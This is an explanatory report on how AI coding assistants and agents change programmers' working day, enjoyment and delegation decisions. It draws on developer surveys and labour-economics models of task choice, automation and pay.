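# How AI assistants change the work people choose to do: programmers' enjoyment, supervision and delegated work

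## What AI assistants do at work, and how enjoyment is measured

AI assistants are programs that write code, text or analysis when a person asks for it. They run on large language models, which learn to produce text and code from large quantities of existing text and code. Programmers were early users, starting in 2021, and the assistants now write a large part of the code that programmers used to type by hand. Other office work is changing in the same way. This changes the task mix of these jobs, meaning the share of working time that goes to each kind of task. People spend less of the day writing and more of it on delegation, which means handing over a whole task while staying responsible for the result, and on supervision, which means specifying, watching, checking and correcting the work.

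People may get more done with AI assistants without liking the resulting job more. To tell whether they like it, we need to know what programmers did before, what the tools do now, and what surveys of happiness at work measure.

### The working day before assistants

Suppose an online shop wants to let customers download their past orders as a spreadsheet. In 2020, this was a small job for one programmer. The programmer first designed the feature, deciding which orders and columns to include and how to handle refunds, and then wrote the code and its tests. *A Survey on What Developers Think About Testing* (2023) explains that there are several types of test. A unit test checks the smallest piece, such as the function that turns one order into one row. An integration test checks that the pieces work together, and an end-to-end test tries the whole system as a customer would. One test failed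 because the dates came out in the wrong format, so the programmer debugged the code to find the cause. A colleague then reviewed the change, reading it for mistakes before it was added to the shop's main code. The job also involved planning, messages and meetings, some of them unscheduled. *Reel Life vs. Real Life* (2021) found such unscheduled meetings in developers' video diaries, for example when a colleague stops by a desk to clarify a task.

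Developers at Microsoft spent little of their day on development, according to the 5,971 responses that Meyer, Barr and colleagues gathered for *Today was a Good Day*. *Satisfaction and Performance of Software Developers during Enforced Work from Home* (2021) gives the shares from that study as 17% for coding, 8% for testing and 5% for code review, and its own respondents reported similar shares during the pandemic. Developers in *Understanding coordination in global software engineering* (2020) reported 5.4 hours a day of programming, 1.6 hours of testing and about two hours of meetings. These add up to a nine-hour day, so they may have overestimated, and "programming" probably included activities that the Microsoft researchers listed separately. On these figures, a tool that took over all the coding would remove about a sixth of the Microsoft developers' day and more than half of the other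 group's.

### From completion to agents

The statistics website Our World in Data dates the first mainstream coding assistants to 2021. The best known was GitHub Copilot, from the company that hosts much of the world's shared code. At launch it offered code completion, which proposes the next few lines while a person types. A programmer working on the spreadsheet feature types the name of a function, and grey text appears suggesting its body. The programmer reads the suggestion, then accepts it, edits it or keeps typing, and a few seconds later another one appears. The programmer still does the design, testing and debugging, and decides what to write next.

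ChatGPT, OpenAI's conversational assistant, followed in November 2022. With chat, the programmer describes the feature in a paragraph, gets back a whole function with an explanation, pastes it into the right file and runs it. When the dates come out wrong, the programmer pastes the error message into the chat. Much of the programmer's work is copying text back and forth and noticing information the assistant lacked, such as the fact that this shop keeps its refunds in a separate table.

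A coding agent has direct access to the files, so the programmer no longer has to carry code back and forth. Agents became established in late 2024 and early 2025, according to *Agents on a leash* (2026) from Stack Overflow, the question-and-answer site for programmers. The programmer writes a specification for a feature and hands it to the agent, which searches the project, edits several files, writes tests, runs them and tries again when they fail. The agent may stop partway through to request permission to run a command. The programmer grants or refuses these requests, steps in if the work drifts, and at the end reads a finished change without having typed any of it. Most of Stack Overflow's respondents (63%) rarely or never let agents run on autopilot.

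The older modes are still in use alongside the newer ones, and one person may use all of them in a morning. DORA, a Google research team that studies how organisations build software, has separate items in its *Survey Questions* for predictive text, chat, "collaborative" use for broad coordinated changes, and an agent mode that runs in the background.

Much of the research on how assistants feel to use concerns completion, and its results need not hold for agents. For a programmer who enjoys composing code but hates looking up the exact names of commands, completion removes the looking up and leaves the composing, while an agent removes both. Agents also change the work of checking. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, note that programmers who used to judge single suggestions may now have to understand changes across files and sessions, monitor work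 of many steps, decide when to intervene and respond to approval requests. They cite an estimate that programmers using Copilot spent about a fifth of their time verifying its suggestions, but there is no reason to expect the same fraction for agents.

The studies have to be told apart by the date of their data and what the participants did, because the same product can be used for different kinds of work. Copilot began as a code completion tool, but by April 2026 it was the most common choice for single-agent work among Stack Overflow's respondents, at 65%.

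### How many programmers use agents

In Stack Overflow's annual survey of 2025, 31% of respondents used AI agents at work. In a smaller survey of 1,100 respondents in late April 2026, 59% did, and daily use had risen from 14% to 37%. The two groups may not be alike, though. The share who used no AI-assisted technology also rose, from 14% to 21%, which conflicts with other evidence from the period. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that 44% of developers used AI tools of any kind in 2023, 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025.

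Stack Overflow's annual survey for 2026, released in October, found that 66% of AI users work with coding agents and 63% with chatbots (*The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!*, 2026). The 66% isn't directly comparable with the earlier 31% and 59%, because it is a share of AI users only and the category seems to combine coding assistants with agents.

JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026) found that 90% of professional developers used coding agents at work at least weekly in May to July 2026, and 68% used them daily. The comparable weekly figure in Stack Overflow's April survey was only 50%. Growth over a few months is unlikely to explain the whole gap. JetBrains counted only people who program as part of their job, whereas Stack Overflow's respondents included students, academic researchers and executives. JetBrains also had more than 15,000 respondents and weighted them to resemble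 the world's developers. Its figure is probably closer for people who program for a living, although JetBrains sells programming tools, including agents, and so has an interest in the result.

Weekly use may still mean very little use. The same survey therefore asked what share of last month's code came from where, and JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026) gives the averages: about 47% written fully by agents, 38% with some AI assistance and 27% by hand. (These add up to more than 100% because respondents picked ranges and JetBrains took the midpoints.) The averages hide three rather different groups:

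- About 31% of developers have agents write most of their code, 84% of it on average.
- About 47% mix agents, assisted writing and some typing of their own.
- About 23% still write some three quarters of their code by hand.

When a survey from 2026 reports how "developers" feel about working with AI, it pools people whose days have little in common.

### Whose choice, and of what

"The kind of work people choose" can mean the tasks within a job, as when a programmer delegates testing to an agent and keeps the design work. It can also mean the job itself, as when someone leaves for a firm that works differently, or the career, as when a student decides against programming or a programmer gives it up. We can infer little about one of these choices from evidence about another. People can rearrange their tasks in an afternoon, but changing careers takes years, and agents have not been in common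 use long enough for many such changes to be visible yet.

Employers make some of these choices. Wilson (2021), reviewing the Microsoft study in *The Daily Life of Software Developers*, highlights how much developers care about control over their workday. Meyer and colleagues advised managers to let developers choose their tools and tasks where possible, which suggests that many managers did not. DORA now asks respondents how mandatory using AI at work feels.

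Pressure can also build without an order from management. Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time* describes research from the University of California, Berkeley, at a US technology company that had not required employees to use AI. Employees took on more tasks, worked faster and for longer, and began prompting AI during lunch and breaks. In one sense they chose this extra work, but it would be risky to treat the new tasks as a sign of what they enjoy.

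Changes of job raise the same difficulty. The share of Stack Overflow's respondents who work in one-person organisations rose from about 4% to 10% in a year. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) presents this as technologists "finding freedom", while the company's blog post on the results mentions layoffs and firms that will not hire. The increase is consistent with both explanations.

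### What the questions measure

Researchers use several measures of how people feel about work, and reports often run them together. The wordings below are typical ones.

| Measure | Meaning | Typical survey question |
|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment | How pleasant a task is while one does it | How much did you enjoy writing these tests? |
| Job satisfaction | An overall judgement of the job, including pay, security and colleagues | All in all, how satisfied are you with your job? |
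| Intrinsic motivation | The wish to do a task for its own sake and not for a reward | Do you agree: "I do this work because it interests me"? |
| Flow | Full absorption in a task, without interruption | In the last three months, how often did you reach a state of flow at work? |

The flow question is similar to DORA's. DORA also asks about burnout and whether people find their work meaningful, but neither can replace a measure of enjoyment. Plenty of meaningful work, for example, is unpleasant to do.

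The measures can move in opposite directions. A programmer may enjoy every hour with an agent and still be dissatisfied with a job that looks less secure each month. In Stack Overflow's 2026 survey, 62% of those who answered had a favourable attitude to using AI tools in their work. Only 22% were happy at work, while 45% were "complacent" and 33% were not happy. The survey page puts the first result under the heading "62% like using AI", but people can favour using a tool without enjoying it.

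The period a question covers also matters. In *Time Warp*, Kumar, Goel and colleagues (2025) asked 484 Microsoft developers in mid-2024 how satisfied they had felt in the past workweek, on a five-level scale from very satisfied to very dissatisfied. Satisfaction with a week falls somewhere between enjoyment of a task and satisfaction with the job. The researchers also asked how many hours developers had spent on each of sixteen activities and what share each would get in an ideal week. Coding took about 11% of the actual week and 20% of the ideal one. The ideal shares show what people want to do more of, but not necessarily what they enjoy. Someone may want more time for documentation because the project needs it.

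### What each kind of study can show

A randomized trial assigns people by lot to work with or without an assistant, so a difference between the groups, beyond what chance would produce, comes from the assistant. No other design settles cause and effect as well. But trials are usually short tests on a few set tasks, with the tools available at the time, and people who enjoy a new tool for an afternoon may not still enjoy it a year later. Wu and colleagues cite a trial in which experienced open-source developers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had sped them up. Timing the work can correct a mistaken belief about speed, but there is no similar check for enjoyment, so researchers have to rely on people's own reports.

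In a natural experiment, a rule or accident gives a tool to some people but not to similar people. For example, GitHub's cut-off for free Copilot access divided open-source developers into two such groups. Researchers can then follow real work over months. Their conclusions depend on the two groups having already been alike, and may not apply to people far from the cut-off.

Usage logs record what people did without relying on memory. Multitudes, a New Zealand company that helps businesses track software work, assessed more than 500 developers who used AI. Scientific American reports that the developers merged 27.2% more approved packages of code on average and submitted 19.6% more work outside their usual hours. The logs don't prove that AI caused either change or show whether anyone minded. Lauren Peate, the company's head, used interviews to look for the reasons, and people described pressure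 to get more done.

Surveys can ask thousands of people directly about their feelings, but the results depend on who answers and how well they remember. Kumar and colleagues invited 6,000 developers and got complete answers from 8% of them, during a company-wide push on security that may have made the week they described unusual. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) notes that respondents to Stack Overflow's survey choose to take part and hear of it mainly through Stack Overflow's own channels. In 2026, Stack Overflow also changed its question about AI use and its criteria for who counts as a professional. Memory is unreliable too. According to *A Survey on What Developers Think About Testing*, developers often say they split their time evenly between writing code and testing it, when testing gets about a quarter. Paid online surveys now also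 attract fake answers. Wu and colleagues kept only 203 of 583 submissions to their survey of agent users, and five of the discarded respondents identified themselves as bots or language models.

A survey taken at one moment also makes it hard to tell cause from effect. Stack Overflow found that 71% of daily AI users view AI positively, compared with 62% of all respondents. Daily use may make people like the tools more, or people who dislike the tools may use them less, which would produce the same gap.

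Interviews and workplace observation reveal people's reasons, as well as things that questionnaire writers hadn't thought to ask about. Kumar and colleagues used twelve interviews to draw up their list of sixteen activities before surveying anyone. However, a dozen interviews can't show how common an experience is, and the Berkeley findings about lunchtime prompting come from a single company.

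## The economics of choosing tasks when some are enjoyable

When an assistant speeds up one task, it also changes how much time a worker spends on the others. Some of the saved time may go to more of the same work, because work that takes less time costs less and people order more of it. The steps that still need a human then fill a larger share of the day. Whether the day becomes more pleasant depends on which steps those are, who decides how to use the saved time, and whether pay changes.

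### How one faster task changes the whole day

Suppose a programmer at the online shop builds features by hand. Each feature takes six hours of writing and two of review, so an eight-hour day yields one feature. The programmer rates writing at 3 points of enjoyment an hour and review at 1, which makes the day worth 20 points. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

With a coding agent, a feature takes one hour of specifying, which the programmer rates at 2 points an hour, and three hours of review, because reading unfamiliar code is slow. A different tool, in the third column of the table, doesn't change the writing but cuts review from two hours to half an hour per feature.

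| In an eight-hour day | By hand | With a coding agent | With a review tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of writing | 6 | 0 | 7.4 |
| Hours of specifying | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Hours of review | 2 | 6 | 0.6 |
| Features finished | 1 | 2 | 1.23 |
| Enjoyment points | 20 | 10 | 22.8 |

The agent doubles output and halves enjoyment. Slower review explains little of the loss. If review still took two hours per feature, the agent day would yield 2.67 features and only 10.7 points. Enjoyment falls mainly because the programmer no longer writes code. For the agent day to match the old one, the programmer would have to rate review at 3.5 points an hour, which is more than writing, or get 10 points of satisfaction from each finished feature, which is conceivable for someone who likes shipping things. The example also assumes that the seventh hour of writing is as pleasant as the first.

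Programmers can fill the day with features only if someone wants them. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, an essay in the economist Alex Imas's newsletter, explains this using the elasticity of demand, which is how strongly purchases respond to price. If the cost of a feature halves and customers order more than twice as many, the shop needs more programming hours than before. If they order only slightly more, it needs fewer hours, and perhaps fewer programmers.

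Automating one step of a job can also make it worthwhile for people to spend longer on each remaining step. In many jobs one bad step spoils the whole product, as a faulty O-ring seal destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. The economists Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb model such jobs in *O-Ring Automation* by multiplying the qualities of the tasks together. Suppose a worker divides eight hours equally among four tasks, and the quality of each is proportional to the time spent on it. If a machine takes over one task, each of the other three gets 2 hours 40 minutes instead of two hours, so its quality rises by a third. Together, these improvements multiply output by 2.37 if the machine does its task as well as the worker did, and output still rises as long as the machine does it more than 42% as well. The firm then gains from concentrating human time on the remaining tasks, whether or not the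 worker likes them.

A worker may also lose an enjoyable step because an AI does the steps before and after it. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) describes a data scientist who defines a business question, finds the data, analyses it, drafts a report and presents it. An AI can do the middle three steps as one chain, and the data scientist then checks only the report. Doing the analysis by hand would break the chain and add another point where a person has to check or produce something. The firm may therefore automate the analysis even if the data scientist does it better than the AI.

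Demirer and colleagues count time and skill as costs and leave out enjoyment, but their argument also applies to enjoyable work. Keeping a step because someone enjoys it takes more time and skill when an AI handles the steps on both sides. Writing an occasional whole feature by hand may therefore take less time and skill than keeping the writing step in every feature. In their data, steps done by AI tend to sit next to each other, and similar steps are more likely to go to AI in occupations where the neighbouring steps do too. Both patterns fit the chaining idea, but a language model supplied the order of the steps in each occupation, so the result depends on how accurate that order is.

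### Taking the gain as free time or as coding by hand

Instead of starting a second feature, the programmer could go home at lunchtime, having earned 5 points from four hours of work with the agent. This is better than the old day only if a free hour is worth more than 3.75 points, and therefore more than an hour of writing. It is better than the two-feature day if a free hour is worth more than 1.25 points.

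If the programmer spends the other four hours only writing code, perhaps for a private tool that nobody reviews, the day comes to 17 points. If they instead build features by hand with the usual review, they finish half a feature and the day comes to 15 points. Each hour moved from hand-building to the agent adds an eighth of a feature and lowers enjoyment by 1.25 points, so each extra feature lowers it by 10 points. With the review tool, the programmer doesn't have to give up enjoyment. The tool saves an hour and a half on one feature, and spending that time writing code brings the day to 23 points.

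These options exist only if the employer doesn't expect two features a day. Evidence from before AI agents suggests that workers often did not take the gain as leisure. Jiang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *AI and the Extended Workday*, used Americans' time diaries from 2004 to 2023 and found that people in occupations more exposed to AI worked longer and had less leisure. The effect was stronger in competitive markets, where workers had little power to keep the gains. Jiang and colleagues conclude that consumers or firms in these markets often captured them instead.

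Managers might still give some weight to enjoyment. Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work*, asked 200 people to act as managers and assign projects to a human or an AI. They knew how accurate each was likely to be, and how much the human would enjoy the project compared with the alternative task. On average, they treated one point of accuracy as worth about 3.5 points of enjoyment. They gave more weight to sparing someone an unpleasant project than to giving them a pleasant one.

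In a second experiment, 600 people valued a point of accuracy as much as 3.0 points of enjoyment on low-stakes projects and 6.1 on high-stakes ones. Collins and colleagues also gave the decisions to 21 language models, and when the stakes were high, 19 of them put more weight on accuracy than people did. The participants came from an online recruitment platform and had no budget to meet. Their choices show that many people think a worker's enjoyment should count, but a manager who has to answer for late features may give it less weight.

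### Who pays for a less pleasant job

When a job gets less pleasant, an employer may have to pay more to keep people in it. Economists call the extra pay a compensating differential, and *Job Amenities and Earnings Inequality* traces the idea to Adam Smith in 1776. Suppose a point of enjoyment is worth $5 to the programmer. The agent day has 10 fewer points, so the programmer needs another $50 a day to be as well off as before. If the second feature is worth more than $50 to the shop after paying for the agent, a raise can leave both sides better off, even though the programmer enjoys the work less.

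The raise depends on the programmer being able to leave. In economics, a worker's rent is how much better their job is than their next best option. A programmer with a rent of $80 a day will stay without a raise and bear the full $50 loss. A programmer with a rent of $30 will leave unless the shop pays at least $20 more. If every employer adopts agents at once, the next best programming job gets worse too, so switching to it no longer restores the lost enjoyment. Pay then has to rise only if people leave programming or stop entering it, which takes years.

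A machine might even cause such a loss without doing any of the work. In *Replaceable but Employed*, Gans (2026) models workers who value both making something useful and the difference their own contribution makes. Once a machine could do the task, the second source of meaning shrinks, even if the firm never uses the machine. If wages adjust, the firm has to pay more to fill the job. For example, if a programmer costs $300 a day and a machine $320, a loss of meaning that raises the programmer's wage to $350 makes the machine the cheaper choice. If existing contracts fix wages, the current workers bear the loss instead, up to the size of their rent, which is how much better the job is for them than their best alternative.

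In theory, unpleasant jobs pay more to compensate workers. A 1980 review by Brown, quoted in *Job Amenities and Earnings Inequality*, found "some clear support for the theory but an uncomfortable number of exceptions." Lavetti (2023), in *Compensating Wage Differentials in Labor Markets*, explains why the estimates are hard to trust. More skilled workers can get jobs that are both better paid and more pleasant, which hides the trade-off between pay and pleasantness. Following the same people from job to job helps, but people choose when to move, and some can't find the job they would prefer.

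More recent Danish data show partial compensation. Chicago Booth Review's *Money Versus Perks* (2025) describes a study by Humlum, Rasmussen and Rose of more than 20,000 people who had recently changed jobs. A 10% wage increase came with a fall of about 5% in the value of everything else about the job, such as stress, security and commuting. These figures compare different jobs, so they don't show that employers raise pay when an existing job gets worse, as they would have to do to compensate programmers who stay where they are.

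The same raise would also suit some people better than others. Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India, and asked workers what guaranteed income would persuade them to give up their jobs. The median answer was 80% of salary among people who valued the work for its own sake and 70% among those who worked mainly for the money. After adjusting for income, occupation and other differences, the average gap was about two percentage points, or five to six after allowing for those who refused every offer. A fifth of all workers refused even 120% of their salary. The question was hypothetical and concerned losing a job altogether, so the answers can't show how much extra pay people would want for doing more review, but they suggest that some would want a lot.

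### Why a firm might automate the tasks its workers like

The discussion so far has treated enjoyment as a benefit that employers might ignore or pay to replace. Gans (2026), in *But I Like Doing This! Enjoyable Tasks, Contracting, and Automation*, gives a reason why a firm might automate a task partly because workers like it. The model assumes an O-ring job, in which the qualities of the tasks are multiplied together to determine output, and workers who will do some tasks in their own time because they enjoy them.

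The firm pays by the hour and can write the contract in two ways. It can price a complete bundle, which fixes the time on every task, or it can set paid floors, where it pays for a minimum time on each task and lets the worker add unpaid time. Suppose the shop wants four hours of review and three of writing, and the programmer will accept that day for $300. With a bundle, the shop pays $300 for the seven hours. With floors, it could pay for only the four hours of review and let the programmer write for three hours unpaid.

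Gans finds that the wage bill is the same under either contract, provided that both can produce the same division of time, even though one appears to include three hours of free labour. One explanation is that the programmer judges the day as a whole. The $300 already reflects how pleasant the writing is, so the programmer will accept four paid hours only at $75 each, compared with about $43 each for seven.

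The contracts differ when the shop wants less of the enjoyable task than the programmer would do voluntarily. Suppose the shop now wants five hours of review and one of writing. A bundle can specify both amounts, but a floor only sets a minimum, so the programmer still writes for three hours. The shop might object to this unpaid work because the extra writing takes attention away from review, and in an O-ring job a careless review spoils good code.

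Automating the writing solves the shop's problem because it leaves no writing for people to do too much of. Gans calls this reason to automate the containment motive. It adds to the more familiar reasons of replacing human labour and changing the scale of production. A firm could therefore automate a task that workers enjoy even when the machine's cost and quality alone would not justify it.

The distortion disappears if a firm can offer a salary for a fully specified bundle of tasks. Many programmers are on salaries, but few employment contracts say how many hours to spend writing code and how many reviewing it, so containment may still matter for them. Managers may control that split in much the same way through deadlines and lists of assigned work. If they do, they have little need to automate a task just to stop people from doing too much of it.

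A firm can also use enjoyable tasks to get workers to accept other work. *Automation and Task Allocation Under Asymmetric Information* (2025) models an employer that doesn't know which tasks each worker prefers. When preferences differ widely, giving workers more of one task can make them willing to take on another, so the firm may produce more at a lower cost by not automating the first. If a programmer accepts reviewing code because the job also includes some writing, automating the writing could hurt the firm by making the programmer less willing to review.

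No one has yet tested the containment motive on workplace data. Payroll records aren't enough, because two jobs can have the same wage and paid hours but different amounts of unpaid work. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans gives the example of a software engineer who uses AI to save time on documentation and routine debugging, then spends extra hours refining a tool for pleasure. Payroll records would hardly reflect this change in the job. Gans asks for records of the time people spend on each task before and after a firm adopts AI, and for workers' own reports of intensity and well-being.

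Such records could separate enjoyment from the other reasons Gans lists for extra work: promotion incentives, deadlines, professional norms and pressure from managers. Unpaid hours worked for pleasure should go to the tasks people like, while hours worked under pressure should go to whatever is due. To test containment, researchers could compare firms that have the same AI tools but different contracts. The expected result is that firms that pay by the hour and can't limit time on a task automate well-liked tasks more often than firms that can limit it.

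### When careful work becomes too expensive to reward

A firm can also keep the human in a task and ask for less effort. *Toward a Bad Job Economy* (Fahn, Li and Sun, 2026), a discussion paper for IZA, a network of labour economists, studies work in which the employer sees the result but can't write effort into the contract. In the model, careful work always produces a good result, but minimal effort sometimes does too, so the employer can't tell from a good result that the worker took care. To make care worthwhile, the firm has to pay more for good results than it would need to compensate the worker for the effort alone, and the worker may keep the excess as a rent.

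To sustain careful work, the pay for a good result must be at least the difference in effort cost between careful and minimal work, divided by 1 − *q*, where *q* is the chance that minimal effort succeeds. The firm must also match what the worker could get elsewhere. Fahn and colleagues assume that AI lowers both effort costs but lowers the cost of minimal effort more. This widens the difference, so the pay needed to sustain careful work can rise.

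AI may make careful work easier yet raise the pay needed to motivate it, as an invented example shows. A good result is worth 100 to the firm, and the worker's outside option is worth 10. Careful work always produces a good result and costs the worker 40 in effort, while minimal work succeeds half the time and costs 10. To make careful work worthwhile for the worker, the firm must pay 30 ÷ 0.5 = 60 for a good result. If AI cuts the two effort costs to 36 and 2, the required pay rises to 34 ÷ 0.5 = 68.

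| | Careful work before AI | Careful work with AI | Minimal effort with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker's pay | 60 | 68 | 12 |
| Worker's gain after effort | 20 | 32 | 10 |
| Firm's average profit | 40 | 32 | 38 |
| Total | 60 | 64 | 48 |

AI could have raised the total from 60 to 64. But the firm earns more by accepting minimal effort at a flat wage of 12, so the total falls to 48, and both sides end up worse off than before AI. The firm can't prevent this by keeping its old contract, because workers can use a chatbot without permission. Under the old pay of 60, a worker with AI gains 24 from careful work but 28 on average from minimal effort.

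The outcome depends on the worker's outside option. In the example, a worker whose alternative is worth more than 16 keeps the careful job, because the firm would have to pay them too much even for minimal effort. If the alternative is worth only 5, the firm switches to the minimal-effort job and its profit rises to 43, so only the worker loses. Fahn and colleagues add that the effect can reinforce itself across a labour market. When good jobs are less profitable, firms advertise fewer vacancies, which worsens every worker's alternatives and makes bad jobs more attractive to employers.

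They define a bad job as one with little discretion or responsibility, which need not make it dull. Their model treats effort only as something workers dislike, although a programmer may enjoy taking care over a design. That programmer needs less extra pay to do careful work, which helps keep the good job profitable. This advantage shrinks if an agent takes over the design and leaves the programmer only the checking.

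The model's main weakness is its assumption about how AI changes the effort that work requires. Fahn and colleagues base it on studies of writing, customer support and similar work, in which AI helped weaker workers most and made acceptable results easier to reach. Agents that also test and review code might reduce the effort of careful work more than the effort of coasting. The difference between the two would then narrow, and employers could reward careful work with less money. The model predicts that among people with poor alternatives who still do the same tasks, performance pay will fall and differences in pay within the job will narrow. Researchers could test both predictions with pay records.

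## Which tasks people hand to an AI and which they keep

Employers limit how far people can rearrange their jobs, but a programmer with a coding agent still makes many small choices a day about what to delegate. For broad types of work, surveys support the common claim that people hand over what they dislike and keep what they enjoy. For example, programmers would much rather delegate writing tests than building new features. But enjoyment doesn't predict well what a particular person will delegate, and programmers use AI heavily on the work they say they like most.

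### The rules people follow

When programmers explain their choices, a few considerations come up repeatedly. At the online shop, they might work like this:

- People delegate work they dislike, such as writing the documentation for the spreadsheet feature.
- They delegate work they can check easily. A glance at the spreadsheet shows whether the dates are right, but a mistake in the treatment of refunds could go unnoticed for months.
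- They delegate when a failure would cost little, as with a prototype that nobody will keep.
- They delegate work that needs little background knowledge. An agent can rename a function without knowing why the shop keeps its refunds in a separate table.
- They delegate when explaining the task and correcting the result takes less effort than doing it.

The last rule was the most common in Wu and colleagues' survey of agent users. Of those surveyed, 59% said they worked without an agent when doing the task themselves would be faster or easier, and 38% said they did so when guiding and correcting the agent would take more effort than the task. But 51% said they also kept work when they wanted to understand a problem deeply or practise a skill, so they may keep tasks they don't enjoy.

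Older answers focused more on what the tools could not do. In *Using AI-Based Coding Assistants in Practice*, Sergeyuk, Golubev and colleagues (2024) sorted 1,559 written answers from programmers about why they did not use AI for particular steps in their work. The most common reason was that they saw no need (22.5%). Inaccurate output came up in 17.7% of answers, distrust or a wish to stay in control in 15.7%, and the assistant's poor handling of context in 14.4%. Only 7.3% mentioned wanting to do the work themselves, for pleasure or to learn.

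Some developers hand work to AI when the stakes are low or the results are easy to check. For *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, Choudhuri, Butler and colleagues (2026) surveyed 331 Microsoft developers in August 2026 and asked an open question about what AI had made possible. Thirty-five described letting AI explore freely where failure would do little harm and reviewing what it found, and seven described splitting work into pieces small enough to verify. Because the question was open, more developers may do these things than mentioned them.

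The rule about effort can be written as a sum. Delegation saves time when *s* + *c* + *p* × *r* is less than *h*. Here *s* is the time needed to specify the task, *c* the time to check the result, *p* the chance that the result is unusable, *r* the time to put it right, and *h* the time to do the task by hand. Suppose the tests for the spreadsheet feature take two hours by hand. Specifying them takes 10 minutes and checking them 30, and there is a 30% chance that the programmer has to write them by hand after all, which adds 36 minutes on average. Delegating takes 76 minutes instead of 120. A one-line fix that takes five minutes by hand is different. If it takes three minutes to describe and four to check, the programmer should just type it. (These numbers are invented.)

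### Disliked work that is hard to check

The rules can conflict. If the tests cover refunds and checking them takes 90 minutes, delegating takes 136 minutes, 16 more than writing them by hand. A programmer who hates writing tests might delegate anyway and lose the 16 minutes, or check for only half an hour and risk missing a mistake. That risk is larger than usual with tests, because programmers rely on them to check other work. An agent that misunderstands how refunds should work can put the same mistake into both the code and the tests, and the tests will pass.

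*AI Where It Matters* (Choudhuri, Badea and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of Microsoft developers about the tasks in their work. The researchers invited 8,000 developers in July 2025 and kept 860 valid responses. Each developer rated the tasks in two or three areas of their work. They rated how valuable and demanding each task was, how accountable they felt for the outcome, and how far they identified with the task, meaning that it matched their interests, expertise or view of themselves. Identification is close to enjoyment, but someone can identify with work that is often unpleasant. The table gives the shares who agreed or strongly agreed.

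| Task | Identify with it | Feel accountable for it |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 97% | 95% |
| Code review | 77% | 86% |
| Mentoring and onboarding | 70% | 62% |
| Testing | 59% | 84% |
| Security and compliance | 52% | 82% |
| Automated building and release | 51% | 75% |
| Documentation | 31% | 69% |

Documentation is the easiest task to give away, since few developers identify with it and fewer feel accountable for it than for most other technical work. Security is harder to give away because, although only half identify with it, four in five feel accountable for it, and a missed flaw may stay hidden until someone exploits it. Developers want AI to take over the drudgery of operations work, such as setting up environments and monitoring systems, but they use it relatively little there because they don't trust the tools or the tools lack context. One developer insisted that anything touching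 live systems stay "behind human gates".

Many developers deal with the conflict by letting the AI produce the work and deciding for themselves whether to use it. A developer in the 2025 survey would not fully delegate the final code review because "my approval puts my name on it". *You Shall Not Pass!* (2026), a later survey of 448 developers by some of the same researchers, found that how accountable developers felt for a task predicted whether they would let AI act and produce work. How much they identified with the task, and how demanding it was, predicted whether they would let AI decide on their behalf. By August 2026, 28 of the 331 developers surveyed by Choudhuri and colleagues described giving AI routine work from start to finish while a person kept the decisions.

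This division makes surveys harder to interpret, because a developer may report keeping a task after handing over nearly all the typing, or report delegating a task but still spend an hour deciding what to accept.

### How well enjoyment predicts delegation

The clearest support for the idea that people keep the tasks they enjoy predates the common use of AI agents. Sergeyuk and colleagues, most of them at JetBrains, analysed responses from 481 programmers, nearly half of whom had more than ten years' experience. The assistants they used most were ChatGPT (72%) and GitHub Copilot (38%). The programmers rated five activities on scales from unpleasant to enjoyable and from "would do it myself" to "would delegate to an AI assistant". They also ticked the steps in which they already used AI.

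| Activity | Enjoyment | Delegation | Use AI in at least one step | Correlation of enjoyment and delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New features | 86% enjoyable | 48% would do it themselves | 87% | −0.04 |
| Refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does) | 64% enjoyable | 49% would delegate | 75% | −0.14 |
| Bug triaging | 36% enjoyable, 32% unpleasant | 46% would delegate, 34% would not | 66% | −0.20 |
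| Comments, documentation and other text | 43% unpleasant | 66% would delegate | 74% | −0.32 |
| Tests | 46% unpleasant | 70% would delegate | 75% | −0.24 |

The results for the five activities fit the claim. Programmers enjoyed tests and documentation least and delegated them most readily, and new features were at the other end on both measures. The last column shows whether programmers who enjoy an activity more than their colleagues do are also less willing to delegate it. A correlation of −1 would mean that enjoyment perfectly predicted refusal, and 0 that it predicted nothing. Even for documentation, where the correlation is strongest, enjoyment accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in willingness to delegate (0.32 squared), and for new features it accounts for almost none.

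Something other than enjoyment must therefore explain much of why programmers kept the work on new features for themselves. One possible reason is that the assistants of 2024 were bad at it. Programmers mentioned inaccurate output in 28% of their answers about new features, compared with 18% across all activities, and they complained about AI wasting time about twice as often for new features as they did overall.

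Building new features, which programmers liked doing, was also the activity in which most of them used AI. 57% used it to generate new code, 57% to brainstorm and 50% to explore unfamiliar code libraries, but only 26% let it put new code directly into the project.

The 2025 survey of 860 Microsoft developers found the same split. Choudhuri and colleagues compared developers' answers, holding constant their experience and their other feelings about a task. When developers identified with a task more strongly by one standard deviation, a measure of how much answers typically vary, their openness to AI support was 0.09 standard deviations lower, but their reported use was 0.15 standard deviations higher. The researchers suggest that developers guard their ownership of such work while using AI to get better at it. People may also spend more hours on tasks they identify with, and so have more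 chances to use AI. The differences in openness and use are small, and previous experience with AI predicted use much better, at 0.41.

Outside programming, too, enjoyment is a weak predictor of which tasks people would hand to an AI. For *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), Shao, Zope and colleagues surveyed 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations between January and May 2025. The workers rated 844 tasks from their own occupations on how much they would want an AI to do each one if it could do it completely. On a scale from 1 to 5, 46% of the tasks averaged above 3. Few averages were near either end of the scale, with about 7% of tasks at 4 or more and 6% at 2 or less.

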